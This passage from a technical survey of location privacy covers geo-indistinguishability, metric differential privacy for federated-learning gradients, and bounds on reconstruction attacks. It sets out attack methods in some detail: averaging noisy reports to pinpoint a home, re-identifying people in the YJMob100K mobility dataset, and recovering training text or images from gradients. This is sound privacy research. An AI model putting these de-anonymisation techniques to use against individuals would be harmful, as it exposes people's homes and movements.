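Noise in the targets partly averages out over many trips if the model trains on squared error, but noise in the inputs does not. Two bus stops 150 metres apart, for example, look almost the same in the noised data, so the model learns a blend of where people go from each. Data from more phones makes the estimate of that blend more precise but can't separate the two stops.

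### What repeated visits reveal

Suppose a phone reports its owner's home location on 50 nights, with fresh noise each time. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so the average of the reports gets closer to the home as their number grows. The root-mean-square error is √6/ε, or about 353 metres, for a single report and 353/√50, or about 50 metres, for the average of 50. After 200 nights it is about 25 metres, roughly the distance between neighbouring houses.

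An attacker can do slightly better by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to the reports, which is the most likely true location under planar Laplace noise. With 50 reports, this reduces the error to about 41 metres.

If a phone adds fresh noise to its data in every round, the averaging step at the end of ST-GIA removes part of that noise. Averaging can also reduce the noise within a single trajectory when the phone stays in one place for a long time. An hour at a clinic, recorded every ten minutes, produces six reports, and their average has an error of about 144 metres.

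Together, *n* reports with independent noise satisfy *n*ε-geo-indistinguishability, where the distance between two trajectories is the largest distance between corresponding points. For 50 reports at ε = 6.9 per kilometre, the guarantee therefore allows the probability of the same reports to differ by a factor of up to 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, between two trajectories 200 metres apart.

An attacker can also reduce the noise when the reports come from different places. Someone on a bus moves along a known road at a plausible speed, so each report also gives information about where they were just before and after it. The attacker can fit a smooth path through the noisy points, and that path will usually be more accurate than the points.

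### Reusing noise and predicting locations

One remedy is to add noise to each place once and reuse the result. This works well when the training data is fixed. If the phone stores the noised trajectory and trains on it in every round, further rounds reveal nothing new about the phone's locations, so averaging doesn't help the attacker.

New data is harder to protect because the phone has to recognise when its owner has returned to a place. GPS readings taken at home vary by several metres, and someone who lives near the edge of a grid cell may get a separate noised point for each side. Reusing a noised point also shows the observer that someone has come back or hasn't moved. Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2013), in *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces*, point out that this breaks the guarantee, because a small difference in the true location can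 completely change what the observer sees. If anyone connects the reused point to a name, every later appearance of it identifies the same person.

Their own method makes the decision to reuse a point private. The phone first predicts an acceptable report from its earlier reports. In their experiments, the prediction is the last freshly noised point. The phone then adds Laplace noise to a set threshold distance and checks whether its true location lies within that noisy distance of the prediction. If it does, the phone sends the old point again. Otherwise, it draws a new one.

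Each check uses some privacy budget, and each new point uses more. With a budget of ε_test per check, ε_noise per new point and a success rate *p*, the average cost per report is

ε_test + (1 − *p*) · ε_noise

If a check costs a fifth as much as a new point and four out of five checks succeed, the total falls by 60%.

On GPS traces from Beijing, the method reduced the average error by up to 40%, or the privacy budget used per report by up to 64%. It could cover 30 reports, about a day's use, and in one setting it lowered the error from five kilometres to three. An error of three kilometres may be fine for a weather forecast, but a next-location model trained on such data would learn little about individual streets.

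The privacy loss still grows with the number of reports, and when a user's movements are hard to predict, repeated failed checks also use up the budget. Once the budget runs out, the phone should in principle stop reporting. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues suggest that in practice it could start a new budget each day, assuming an attacker can't exploit any link between days, but that assumption clearly fails for a person's home.

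*Channel Chart Location Privacy Based on Geo-Indistinguishability* by Passah, de Lamare and Chorti (2026) still describes the privacy loss that builds up over repeated queries as a major vulnerability. It cites newer prediction methods that bring the loss per query close to zero in some cases, and PrivLocAd, a location-based advertising system that protects against long-term observation.

### Guarantees for correlated movement

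Another approach builds the connections between locations into the privacy definition. In Pufferfish privacy, the data holder specifies which facts are secret, such as whether someone was at a clinic on Monday, and a set of probability models for how the data might have arisen. An observer whose beliefs match one of these models must learn little about any secret from the output. A model of movement can include the high probability that someone seen near the clinic at noon was still near it five minutes later.

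Such guarantees can fail when the data holder publishes more than one result. Suppose an observer believes that a person had an independent 50% chance of visiting a clinic on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. One result shows only whether the total number of visits on Monday and Tuesday was odd, and another shows only whether the total over all three days was odd. Neither result alone changes the observer's estimate for any single day, but together they reveal whether the person went on Wednesday.

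In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) prove that Pufferfish privacy needs extra conditions, similar to those of differential privacy, for privacy losses to add up predictably. They also show how to convert existing differentially private methods to Pufferfish privacy by adjusting ε according to how strongly one entry influences the others. On Markov chains, in which each step depends only on the one before, their methods were considerably more accurate than earlier ones.

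The guarantee still depends on the chosen models. Movement models built from commuters' data may underestimate how much one location reveals about the next for someone with an unusual routine. The framework also assumes a data holder who sees the true records, whereas in federated learning the data on each phone has to be protected from the server.

### Distance along roads

Planar Laplace noise can place a driver's reported location in a lake. An attacker with a map can move the point back to a road, as ST-GIA does with its guesses. The phone may as well do this itself, since it usually makes the data more useful. Moving a noised point to the nearest road doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it is post-processing.

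Takagi, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability*, go further and replace the straight-line distance in the definition with the shortest distance by road, *d*ₛ. They represent the road network as a set of points joined by segments. If the user is at point *v*, the phone reports point *o* with a probability proportional to

e^(−ε·*d*ₛ(*v*, *o*)/2)

The exponent is halved because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 also depends on *v*. That constant can contribute as much to the ratio between two locations as the exponential term does.

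The road distance between two points is never shorter than the straight line, so every method that satisfies ordinary geo-indistinguishability also satisfies the road version once its output is on the network, but a method that satisfies the road version may not satisfy the ordinary one. For example, two houses on opposite banks of a river might be 100 metres apart in a straight line but three kilometres apart by road. With ε = 6.9 per kilometre, the ordinary definition allows a report to be at most twice as likely from one house as from the other. The road version allows a factor of about a billion, so a report may well reveal which bank the person lives on.

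In return, the reported locations are more useful. Takagi and colleagues compared their method with planar Laplace noise moved to the nearest road point, using maps of Tokyo and Akita. For the same error in the attacker's best guess, their method reported locations closer to the true ones by road. The advantage was larger in Akita, where road distances differ more from straight-line distances. On a straight road, where the two distances are equal, adding points to the network made their method less accurate and planar Laplace noise more accurate.

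They also improved the trade-off by restricting which points a phone can report. On an artificial map with four popular places, this reduced the average displacement from 328 to 290 metres. The attacker's expected error rose from 90% to 98% of the displacement, so the attacker could hardly do better than assume the reported point was the true location. The calculation assumes that the designer knows how likely people are to be at each place.

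### More noise where fewer people live

Moving a reported location by 289 metres hides someone among thousands of people in central Tokyo, but in the countryside there may be only empty fields within that distance. In *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy*, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2015) stretch or shrink distances according to an area's density, so that the noise is larger outside the city centre. They tested this on check-ins from Gowalla and a similar network, Brightkite, and found better overall privacy than with standard planar Laplace noise.

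A more recent proposal, *SLDP* (Kroshnin and Suvorikova, 2026), learns the density from the users. The server divides the map into cells and asks each phone which cell it is in, and the phones add noise to their answers. The server splits a cell only if each of the smaller cells appears to contain at least *k* users. The final cell is the user's privacy region, and the guarantee makes it hard to tell where in that region the user is. More rounds of splitting don't use more privacy budget, because the phone's true answers would be the same anywhere in the region.

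The method does not hide which region someone is in, and a region with many people can still be sensitive. If all *k* users in a cell are at the same hospital, knowing a user's cell reveals that they are at the hospital. Passah and colleagues describe other methods that vary the protection by type of place, for example by protecting a home more strictly than a shopping centre.

### How much noise useful protection takes

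Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, criticise researchers for relying on the definition without asking what the numbers mean. They restate it as a limit on an attacker who has to choose between two equally likely places. Whatever the report, the attacker's chance of error is at least

1 / (1 + e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)))

For a factor of 4 this is 20%, which matches the 80% belief in the table above. Papers on the subject have used factors between 1.4 and 10 within their chosen radius. At 10, the attacker can be right 91% of the time, so the locations are hardly indistinguishable.

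Oya and colleagues take 60% as a reasonable limit on the attacker's success. To stay within that limit for a radius of 200 metres, the noise must displace reported locations by about one kilometre on average, and 5% of reports are then more than 2.3 kilometres off. In general, the average displacement has to be about five times the protected radius.

One improvement is to move each noised point to a nearby location that is more plausible given where people usually go. With plausibility estimated from Gowalla check-ins, this reduced the average displacement to about three times the protected radius. It reduced the largest displacements much less, and 5% of reports were still more than about ten times the radius from the true location.

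Oya and colleagues also compared planar Laplace noise with Gaussian noise and with noise spread evenly over a circle. At the same average displacement, the attacker made more mistakes on average with both alternatives, except at settings where the attacker was right more than 90% of the time. These alternatives also produced fewer extreme reports.

Neither alternative has the same worst-case guarantee, though. If a phone adds noise within a circle of one kilometre, a report 1.1 kilometres from the clinic proves that its owner was not there. With Gaussian noise, a rare distant report can shift the odds between two nearby places much further than planar Laplace noise can. It is reasonable to accept a worse average in exchange for a firm limit when a system has to protect everyone against unknown attackers. But Oya and colleagues are right that the limit is worth little if the attacker can still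 succeed 80% of the time.

They suggest choosing ε by the attacker's chance of error and finding ways to make the noise less harmful, rather than abandoning the definition. Andrés and colleagues had already proposed a way to do the latter for restaurant searches. To find restaurants within 300 metres, the phone requests all those within 990 metres of its noised location, then uses its true location to discard any that are too far away. With ε = 6.9 per kilometre, the results are complete at least 95% of the time, and in Paris the extra data comes to about 318 kilobytes. A phone that trains a model can't do the equivalent, because any correction based on its true location would enter the gradient and undo the protection.

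They also suggest asking questions whose answers depend less on a single location, for instance by combining several queries on the phone. The natural equivalent in federated learning is central differential privacy, which adds noise only to the sum of many people's updates but requires a trusted server.

### A test on 100,000 trajectories

A server that perfectly inverted the gradients of many phones would hold a collection of noised trajectories. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) studied what someone can learn from such a collection. They used YJMob100K, a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers had replaced coordinates with cells in a 200-by-200 grid over an unnamed area, and dates with day numbers.

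The researchers identified the city by comparing the density of records with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every rotation and mirror image of the grid. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then shifted the grid in small steps to improve the fit, which gave them real coordinates for each cell.

The dates were inferred from the pattern of working days. Five weekdays, including a Tuesday, looked like holidays, and only one sequence of Japanese holidays between 2015 and 2024 matched them. The Tuesday was 22 October 2019, when the emperor's enthronement ceremony took place, so the data began on 15 September 2019. An unusually quiet Saturday coincided with Typhoon Hagibis.

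With places and dates restored, very little outside knowledge was enough to single someone out:

| What the attacker knows | Share of people with a unique match |
|---|---|
| One place and time | about 13% |
| Two places and times | about 97% |
| Home and workplace cells | about 68% |
| Home, workplace and one other frequent place | about 91% |

A unique match does not by itself reveal who a person is, and the researchers did not try to identify anyone, for ethical reasons. But an employer or a former partner would often know enough to find a person's trajectory and see everywhere else they went.

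These shares are for the data as published, without geo-indistinguishable noise. When Mishra and colleagues added planar Laplace noise with a protected radius of one kilometre, Nagoya was still the best match. Geo-indistinguishability is meant to leave differences between cities visible, so this is not a failure of the definition, and the server in a federated system often knows the city anyway. The more important effect is on the inferred home locations, which the noise made less accurate, though Mishra and colleagues describe the increase in error as limited.

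An attacker could probably do better by averaging reports. If the noise allows the probability of a given report to differ by up to a factor of 4 between two places one kilometre apart, a single report has a root-mean-square error of about 1.8 kilometres. Averaging one report from home on each of 75 nights reduces this to about 200 metres, less than half the width of a grid cell. A phone that recorded every half hour from ten in the evening to six in the morning would produce 1,200 reports over the same period, reducing the error to about 50 metres.

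The study also tested a version of randomised response, in which each record gives either the true cell or a random other one. At ε of 2 or less, this protected homes and workplaces well but ruined the estimates of where the population was. At 6 or more, the estimates were good again, but the attacker could also find homes and workplaces well. With 40,000 cells and ε = 6, a record gives the true cell only about 1% of the time. But out of 1,200 records made at home, about 12 would contain the home cell, and the rest would be spread so thinly that no other cell would be likely to appear more than two or three times.

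## Metric privacy applied to gradients and model parameters

The definition behind geo-indistinguishability works for any secrets that have a defined distance between them, including gradients and model parameters. The allowed factor is again e^(ε·*d*), where *d* is now the distance between two such vectors. The phone trains on its true data and adds noise to what it sends. The designer must choose a distance, such as the straight-line distance between two models' parameters or the angle between two gradients.

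Metric privacy can need much less noise than ordinary local differential privacy. In ordinary local differential privacy, each phone clips its update to length *C*, and the noise has to hide the difference between any two clipped updates, which can be 2*C* apart. With metric privacy, the designer might decide that only updates within *C*/10 of each other need to look alike. Laplace noise can then be a twentieth as large for the same allowed factor between the probabilities of any output. But distant updates stay easy to tell apart. If the allowed factor is 4 at a distance of *C*/10, it is 4²⁰, or about a trillion, at 2*C*.

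### Hiding a client within a group

*Group privacy for personalized federated learning* (Galli, Biswas et al., 2022) uses these visible differences to group clients. A single model is a poor compromise when clients have very different data, as commuters and night-shift workers would. Personalised federated learning can instead train one model per group, but the server then has to work out which updates belong together, which ordinary local differential privacy is designed to prevent. Noise based on distance can hide a client among similar clients while leaving the groups distinguishable.

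A round has four steps:

1. The server sends *k* candidate models to each selected client.
2. The client finds the candidate that fits its data best and trains it.
3. The client adds noise to the trained parameters and sends them back, without saying which candidate it chose or how much data it has.
4. The server sorts the noised models into *k* clusters of nearby points and averages each cluster to get the next candidates.

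The noise is planar Laplace noise extended from 2 dimensions to *n*, the number of parameters. If the true parameters are *v*, the density of reporting *z* is

*K* · e^(−ε‖*z* − *v*‖), with *K* = ε^*n* · Γ(*n*/2) / (2π^(*n*/2) · Γ(*n*))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For *n* = 2, the constant is ε²/(2π), the same as for locations on a map. The same triangle inequality proves the guarantee. To draw the noise, the client picks a length from a gamma distribution with shape *n* and scale 1/ε. It then picks a direction by drawing *n* independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to that length. The average length is *n*/ε.

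Each client sets ε according to the length of its own update δ:

ε = *n* / (ν‖δ‖)

The noise is then on average ν times as long as the update, and the exponent ε·*d* is *n*/ν for two models separated by the update's length, ‖δ‖. Galli and colleagues reason that clients with similar data make similar updates, so the models of the other clients in a group should lie within about ‖δ‖ of a client's own.

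This choice of ε undermines the guarantee. The proof requires the same ε for every possible secret, but here ε depends on the client's private update. A client whose update is zero adds no noise. In a large model, the length of the noise also stays very close to its average, so a server that knows ν can estimate the length of the true update from what it receives. With 1.2 million parameters, the estimate would be accurate to about 0.1%. The client could avoid this problem by using an ε fixed in advance.

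### How the guarantee weakens with dimension and rounds

Even if the client fixes ε, the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. With ν = 5, the exponents for the three models that Galli and colleagues trained are as follows:

| Task | Parameters | Exponent *n*/ν per round |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial linear data | 2 | 0.4 |
| Predicting hospital charges | 11 | 2.2 |
| Recognising handwritten characters | 1,206,590 | 241,318 |

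The artificial data came from 100 clients in two groups, whose true parameters were (5, 6) and (4, −4.5). A single shared model landed between these two pairs. With ν = 5, two candidate models came close to both pairs. Exponents add up over rounds, and the total for the client selected most often reached 2.4.

The hospital experiment treated 2,947 US healthcare providers as clients. A small network predicted the cost of a service from its type and the provider's longitude and latitude. The error fell most when the number of candidate models rose from one to three, and five or seven gave the best and most consistent results. With five candidates and ν = 5, the median client had a total exponent of 5.9, and the highest total was 22. These totals are hard to interpret because each round's exponent applies at a distance equal to the length of that round's update. As updates get shorter, later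 rounds protect a client only among ever closer models.

For the handwriting task, the researchers rotated the images of about half the clients to create two groups. Accuracy was 83.2% without noise, 83.5% at ν = 3 and 81.2% at ν = 5, but fell to 56.1% at ν = 15. They also ran the gradient-matching attack of Zhu, Liu and Han under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per batch and one local step. The attack recovered the image fully at ν = 0.001 and at least partly up to ν = 0.1, but failed at ν = 1 and above. Noise at ν = 3 was therefore enough to stop this attack without reducing accuracy.

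The noise would not stop an attacker who has a candidate image and checks the update only in the direction that image would produce. At ν = 5, the signal in that direction is about 220 times as large as the noise. The enormous exponent in the table reflects the risk from this attacker, but it is of little use for judging the risk from gradient matching.

In a follow-up, *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning*, Galli, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested whether separate models treat minorities more fairly. In the handwriting data, the majority group of 1,736 clients had upright images and the minority group of 382 had rotated ones. The correct output was 1 for even labels and 0 for odd ones in the majority group, and the reverse in the minority group. Separate models reduced the gap between the groups on all three fairness measures. Even with the most noise tested, the gap was smaller than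 for a single model without noise. But giving the groups opposite rules strongly favours separate models, so the benefit would probably be smaller with more realistic differences.

Personalisation also requires revealing to the server roughly which group a client belongs to. Galli and colleagues suggest using it, for example, to recommend news by political affiliation, but users may want to hide that affiliation.

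### Drawing a new direction

The other mechanism protects the angle between gradients. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Directional Noise to Deep Learning*, took it from work by Weggenmann and Kerschbaum on periodic data, such as sleep records, where a time in the cycle corresponds to a direction on a circle. Their version of DP-SGD handles each example as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and rescale it to length 1. Call the result μ.
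2. Replace μ with a random vector *y*, also of length 1, drawn from the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which favours directions close to μ.
3. Average the new vectors over the batch and update the model.

The density of *y* is

*C*ₙ(κ) · e^(κ μ·*y*)

The dot product μ·*y* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and *C*ₙ(κ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At κ = 0 every direction is equally likely. As the concentration κ grows, *y* tends to be closer to μ.

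The constant is the same for any two gradients μ and μ′, so the ratio of the densities is e^(κ(μ − μ′)·*y*). Since *y* has length 1, this ratio is at most e^(κ‖μ − μ′‖). The straight line between two points on a sphere is never longer than the arc between them, so the ratio is also at most e^(κθ), where θ is the angle between the gradients in radians. The mechanism therefore satisfies metric privacy for angles, with ε = κ.

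Gaussian noise in DP-SGD is equally likely to point in any direction, and its privacy guarantee needs a small δ, which directional noise doesn't. Directional noise also hides the gradient's length completely, because every gradient is first rescaled to the same length, whereas clipping leaves short gradients unchanged. Rescaling alone wouldn't prevent reconstruction because, like clipping, it preserves the gradient's direction, which an attacker can use to reconstruct the data.

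The intended advantage of directional noise is that the gradient keeps roughly its original direction, so the model learns faster. In large models this happens only at very high κ. For *n* parameters and κ well below *n*, the average cosine between the old and new directions is about κ/*n*. With the 13,700-parameter image classifier from the earlier examples, the numbers are:

| κ | Average cosine | Corresponding angle | Largest factor between any two gradients |
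|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 90.0° | 7.4 |
| 50 | 0.0036 | 89.8° | about 10⁴³ |
| 500 | 0.036 | 87.9° | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| 300,000 | 0.98 | 12° | above 10^260,000 |

For moderate κ, the new direction is nearly at right angles to the old one, as it is with Gaussian noise. The two mechanisms behave almost identically in this range if the Gaussian version also rescales its output to length 1. A concentration of κ then corresponds to a noise multiplier of about √*n*/κ, so with 13,700 parameters, κ = 117 is roughly equivalent to σ = 1.

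The last column of the table follows because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so one use of a record satisfies ordinary differential privacy with ε = 2κ. Faustini and colleagues extend this to the whole training run by assuming that batches don't overlap, so that each record counts once. That covers only one pass through the data, but they trained for up to 90. Adding up ε over 90 passes gives a total of 180 when κ = 1.

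### Experiments on images

Faustini and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a two-layer fully connected network. The two kinds of ε measure different things, so the researchers compared the noise by its effect on accuracy and resistance to attacks. They used a recent membership inference attack and the cosine-matching reconstruction attack of Geiping and colleagues.

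The table shows results for LeNet on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. A membership score of 50 means the attack does no better than guessing, and a higher reconstruction error means better protection.

| Noise | Accuracy, ten classes | Membership score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 78.5 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1 | 37.4% | 51.1 | 1.28 |
| Gaussian, ε = 8 | 46.6% | 51.6 | 1.24 |
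| Gaussian, ε = 50 | 48.9% | 51.7 | 0.79 |
| Directional, ε = 1 | 50.7% | 50.8 | 1.46 |
| Directional, ε = 50 | 51.4% | 50.8 | 1.39 |
| Directional, ε = 500 | 51.4% | 57.1 | 0.77 |
| Directional, ε = 300,000 | 51.6% | 66.0 | 0.37 |

On these photographs, directional noise was clearly better. At a setting of 50, it gave higher accuracy than any Gaussian setting and a higher reconstruction error. The models in the membership tests were trained with different settings, though, so a row doesn't describe a single model.

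The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, LeNet reached 83.9% accuracy with Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and 81.9% with directional noise at 50, and neither method was clearly better overall. With almost any noise, membership inference on this dataset was close to random guessing. On a set of 1,484 face photographs of 106 people, LeNet included the right person in its top ten predictions 32.0% of the time without noise. This fell to 9.6% with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and 11.8% with directional noise at 1. Random guessing would score 9.4%, so neither noisy model was of much use.

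Accuracy on CIFAR hardly changed between directional settings of 1 and 300,000, which is surprising because the noisy directions at the low end are almost random. Averaging over batches of 512 and 90 passes recovers some of the signal. For some datasets, the researchers also split the gradient into parts and added noise to each separately. This preserves more of the direction, but weakens the guarantee as the number of parts grows. The results therefore don't show that directional noise gives more accuracy for the same formal privacy.

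### Language models and split learning

Directional noise did less well on text. In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small parts of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on film reviews and on sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Membership inference was too weak and erratic for a useful comparison of the two kinds of noise, so they relied on two reconstruction attacks: Decepticons, in which a malicious server alters the model, and LAMP, which matches gradients and uses a language model to favour plausible text.

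Against Decepticons, directional noise gave BERT a better trade-off on two datasets of short texts, while Gaussian noise was better on longer film reviews. Neither type of noise was clearly better for GPT-2. Against LAMP, which was tested only on BERT, Gaussian noise protected the long reviews better, but neither type was clearly better on the short texts.

Faustini and colleagues scored reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score can understate what leaks. For example, LAMP reconstructed "who has seen my snorkel?" as "whokel scene has mynorkel?", which scored only 0.222. They also note that no known theoretical relationship connects the ε of metric privacy with that of standard differential privacy, so comparisons have to rely on imperfect tests like this one.

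*Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses directional noise in split learning, a relative of federated learning in which the client keeps a model's first and last layers and the server runs the middle ones. The server receives gradients for the activations where the model is split. When a client fine-tunes a language model, the labels are the next words of its private text, so an attacker who recovers the labels also recovers the text.

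Their defence draws a new direction for the gradient but keeps its length, unlike the 2022 method. It also computes the exposed gradient from only some of the words and multiplies each word's contribution by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000. On Llama-3-8B with programming instructions, an attack scored 1.00 on ROUGE-L without any defence, 0.35 with the full defence at a directional ε of 1,024, and 0.20 at 512. The defended model predicted text about as well as the undefended one.

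Without the random multiplication, the score at ε = 1,024 rose from 0.35 to 0.71, so directional noise and missing words were not enough against an attack that also uses the gradient's length. Directional noise mattered more against cosine matching, which ignores overall length. Adding it to the other two measures reduced the score from 0.37 to 0.17 at ε = 1,024 and to 0.09 at ε = 512.

Miao and colleagues also tried an attacker who estimates the overall scale during the search, who did no better. But an attacker who knows the range of multipliers could first divide the gradient by the midpoint, 1,750. Each word's contribution would then be off by at most about 14%, so the multiplication may protect much less than the test suggests.

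### When similar gradients come from different data

A privacy guarantee based on the angle between gradients protects locations only to the extent that nearby locations produce gradients with similar directions. They do in a simple case where a phone trains on one location (*x*₁, *x*₂) in a city 30 kilometres wide, with coordinates rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The weight and bias gradients of a neuron in the first layer are *g* · (*x*₁, *x*₂, 1), where *g* depends on the model's error. Moving the location 200 metres east from (0.3, −0.8) turns this vector by about 0.6 degrees, while moving it ten kilometres east turns it by about 24 degrees. For this neuron alone, κ = 140 would allow the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 4 between the two locations 200 metres apart.

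But *g* can change sign, so two visits to the same clinic can produce gradients that point in opposite directions if the model guesses too far east after one and too far west after the other. In a model with separate parameters for each place, the gradients for those parameters are at right angles for any two places, whether they are next door or in different cities.

Very different data can also produce the same gradient, as in the earlier example where a clinic at kilometre 0 and a home at kilometre 10 together looked like a place at kilometre 5. Photographs are harder still, because a small change in lighting may change the gradient's direction a lot while the person remains easy to recognise.

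Rescaling to length 1 makes the angle especially unstable late in training. If a gradient has length 0.001, a sideways change of 0.001 turns it by 45 degrees. Translating κ into a guarantee in metres would require a limit on how fast the gradient's direction can change with location, for the model in every round. Without that limit, the guarantee for any two photographs or places is the worst-case factor e^(2κ). Keeping this factor to 4 for a single gradient requires κ of about 0.7, which leaves the direction almost random in a model with thousands of parameters. Laplace noise on unclipped parameters has no finite worst-case factor, because two models can be any distance apart.

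## What the guarantees prove about reconstruction

Factors such as e^ε and e^(2κ) limit how well an attacker can tell two possible inputs apart. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has to find the right input among thousands or millions. The same factors limit the attacker's chance of success, but that limit also depends on what the attacker knew beforehand and how close a guess has to be to count as a success.

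### Guessing one location out of thousands

Suppose a phone sends one output that satisfies local differential privacy with δ = 0, and the attacker knows only that its owner was at one of *m* equally likely places. After the output *y* arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability of place *x*:

Pr(*x* | *y*) = Pr(*y* | *x*) / Σ Pr(*y* | *x*′)

The sum runs over all *m* places. Differential privacy makes each of the other *m* − 1 terms at least e^(−ε) times as large as Pr(*y* | *x*), so

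Pr(correct guess) ≤ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1) · e^(−ε)) = e^ε / (*m* − 1 + e^ε)

The New York bus data from the ST-GIA experiments contains 5,136 locations. For that number of places, the limits are:

| ε | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 37% |
| 10 | 81% |

No proof could lower these limits, because one form of randomised response reaches them. Under this scheme, the phone reports its true place with exactly the probability in the table, and otherwise reports another place chosen at random.

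Real attackers rarely consider all places equally likely. Let *p*₀ be the chance, before the attacker sees the output, that their best guess is right. Under differential privacy, the output can multiply the odds of a right guess by at most e^ε, so the chance of a right guess is at most *p*₀e^ε / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀e^ε). If the attacker initially thinks there is a 30% chance that someone is at home, the limit is 54% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 5.

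Accepting approximate guesses also raises *p*₀. ST-GIA counts a guess within 500 metres as a success. If the busiest circle of that radius contains 50 of the 5,136 locations, *p*₀ rises from 0.02% to about 1%, and the limit at ε = 5 rises from 2.8% to 59%.

For geo-indistinguishability, the same derivation gives a limit of 1 / Σ e^(−ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)), where the sum includes *x* itself. With places 100 metres apart on a grid and ε = 6.9 per kilometre, the limit is about 7.6%. Extending the grid by another ten kilometres hardly changes it, because the guarantee makes only nearby places hard to distinguish from the true one.

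### Reconstruction robustness

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) applied this kind of reasoning to trained models. Their informed adversary knows every training record except one, as well as the training algorithm and the finished model, and tries to reconstruct the missing record. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but a defence that stops the informed adversary also stops weaker ones.

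A training procedure *M* is (*r*, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for any set of known records and any attack *R*,

Pr( ℓ(*z*, *R*(*w*)) ≤ *r* ) ≤ γ

Here *z* is the missing record, drawn from a distribution that represents the attacker's prior knowledge. *w* is the output of *M* on all the records, and ℓ measures the reconstruction error. Someone has to choose ℓ and *r* for each application. In a photograph of a car, for example, recovering the licence plate may do all the harm, even if the reconstruction gets the background wrong.

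If *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy, it is reconstruction robust with γ = *p*₀e^ε, where *p*₀ is the best chance of getting within *r* of the record without seeing *w*. If *M* trained only on the known records, its output would be independent of *z*, so every attack would succeed with probability at most *p*₀. Adding *z* to the training data makes any outcome, including a successful attack, at most e^ε times as likely.

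Balle and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose an attacker must choose between two records and starts with odds of e^ε to 1 in favour of one of them. If seeing the output never improves the attacker's success rate for any pair of records, the training satisfies ε-differential privacy. Full differential privacy is therefore equivalent to protecting every pair in this way, which is essentially protection against membership inference.

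### Tighter bounds for DP-SGD

For DP-SGD, the bound *p*₀e^ε is usually far too high, because Gaussian noise very rarely produces an output that reveals as much as ε allows. Hayes and Mahloujifar derived a tighter bound directly from the noise. Without the target record in the training data, an attack succeeds with probability at most *p*₀. They consider every set of outputs that has probability *p*₀ without the record, and their bound is the highest probability that any of these sets has when the record is included.

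If the record takes part in every step, the bound has a simple formula, which appears in a paper by Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*:

γ = 1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*₀) − √*T*/σ )

Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, *T* is the number of steps and σ is the noise multiplier. With one step, σ = 1 and ten equally likely candidates, noise alone exceeds 1.28 in 10% of cases. The record's own contribution can add up to 1, which raises that share to 38.9%, so no attacker can succeed more than 38.9% of the time. The older formula that Balle and colleagues derived from Rényi DP gives a limit of 52%. The formula *p*₀e^ε + δ, with the ε of 5.3 that corresponds to σ = 1, gives a limit far above 100%.

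The formula also shows how quickly protection fades when a server sees several noised gradients of the same record, again with σ = 1:

| Gradients seen | Ten candidates | 5,136 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 0.54% |
| 4 | 76% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 93% |

With random sampling, the upper bound has no simple formula. Hayes and Mahloujifar simulate a million noise vectors, compute the ratio of each vector's likelihood with the record present to its likelihood without it, and keep the share *p*₀ with the highest ratios. This becomes impractical for very large datasets and very small *p*₀. Kaissis and colleagues use a series approximation that takes about 1.5 seconds, but they warn that an unverified approximation may not be a valid upper bound.

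To test how tight their bound is, Hayes and Mahloujifar built an attack that picks the target record from a list of candidates. At each step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records from the noised gradient, then takes the dot product of the remainder with each candidate's clipped gradient. The attacker adds up each candidate's results over all steps and chooses the candidate with the highest total. When sampling leaves the target record out of most steps, the attacker adds up only the highest values for each candidate.

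The researchers ran this attack on a classifier for small colour photographs, with ten candidates and every record in every step. Its success rate was close to the bound at each of the three values of ε they tested. Applying the closed formula to those settings gives the limits in this table:

| ε | Model accuracy | Limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | about 16% |
| 10 | 89.1% | about 76% |
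| 100 | 91.3% | almost 100% |

Without differential privacy, the model reached 93.9%. The gap between the attack and the bound widened for longer lists and larger ε, so the bound may be loose in those cases.

The same ε can also give quite different protection. With ε = 4 and 100 steps, Hayes and Mahloujifar varied the share of records used in each step and adjusted the noise to keep ε constant. At a share of 1%, the bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At 99%, the figures were 35% and 32%.

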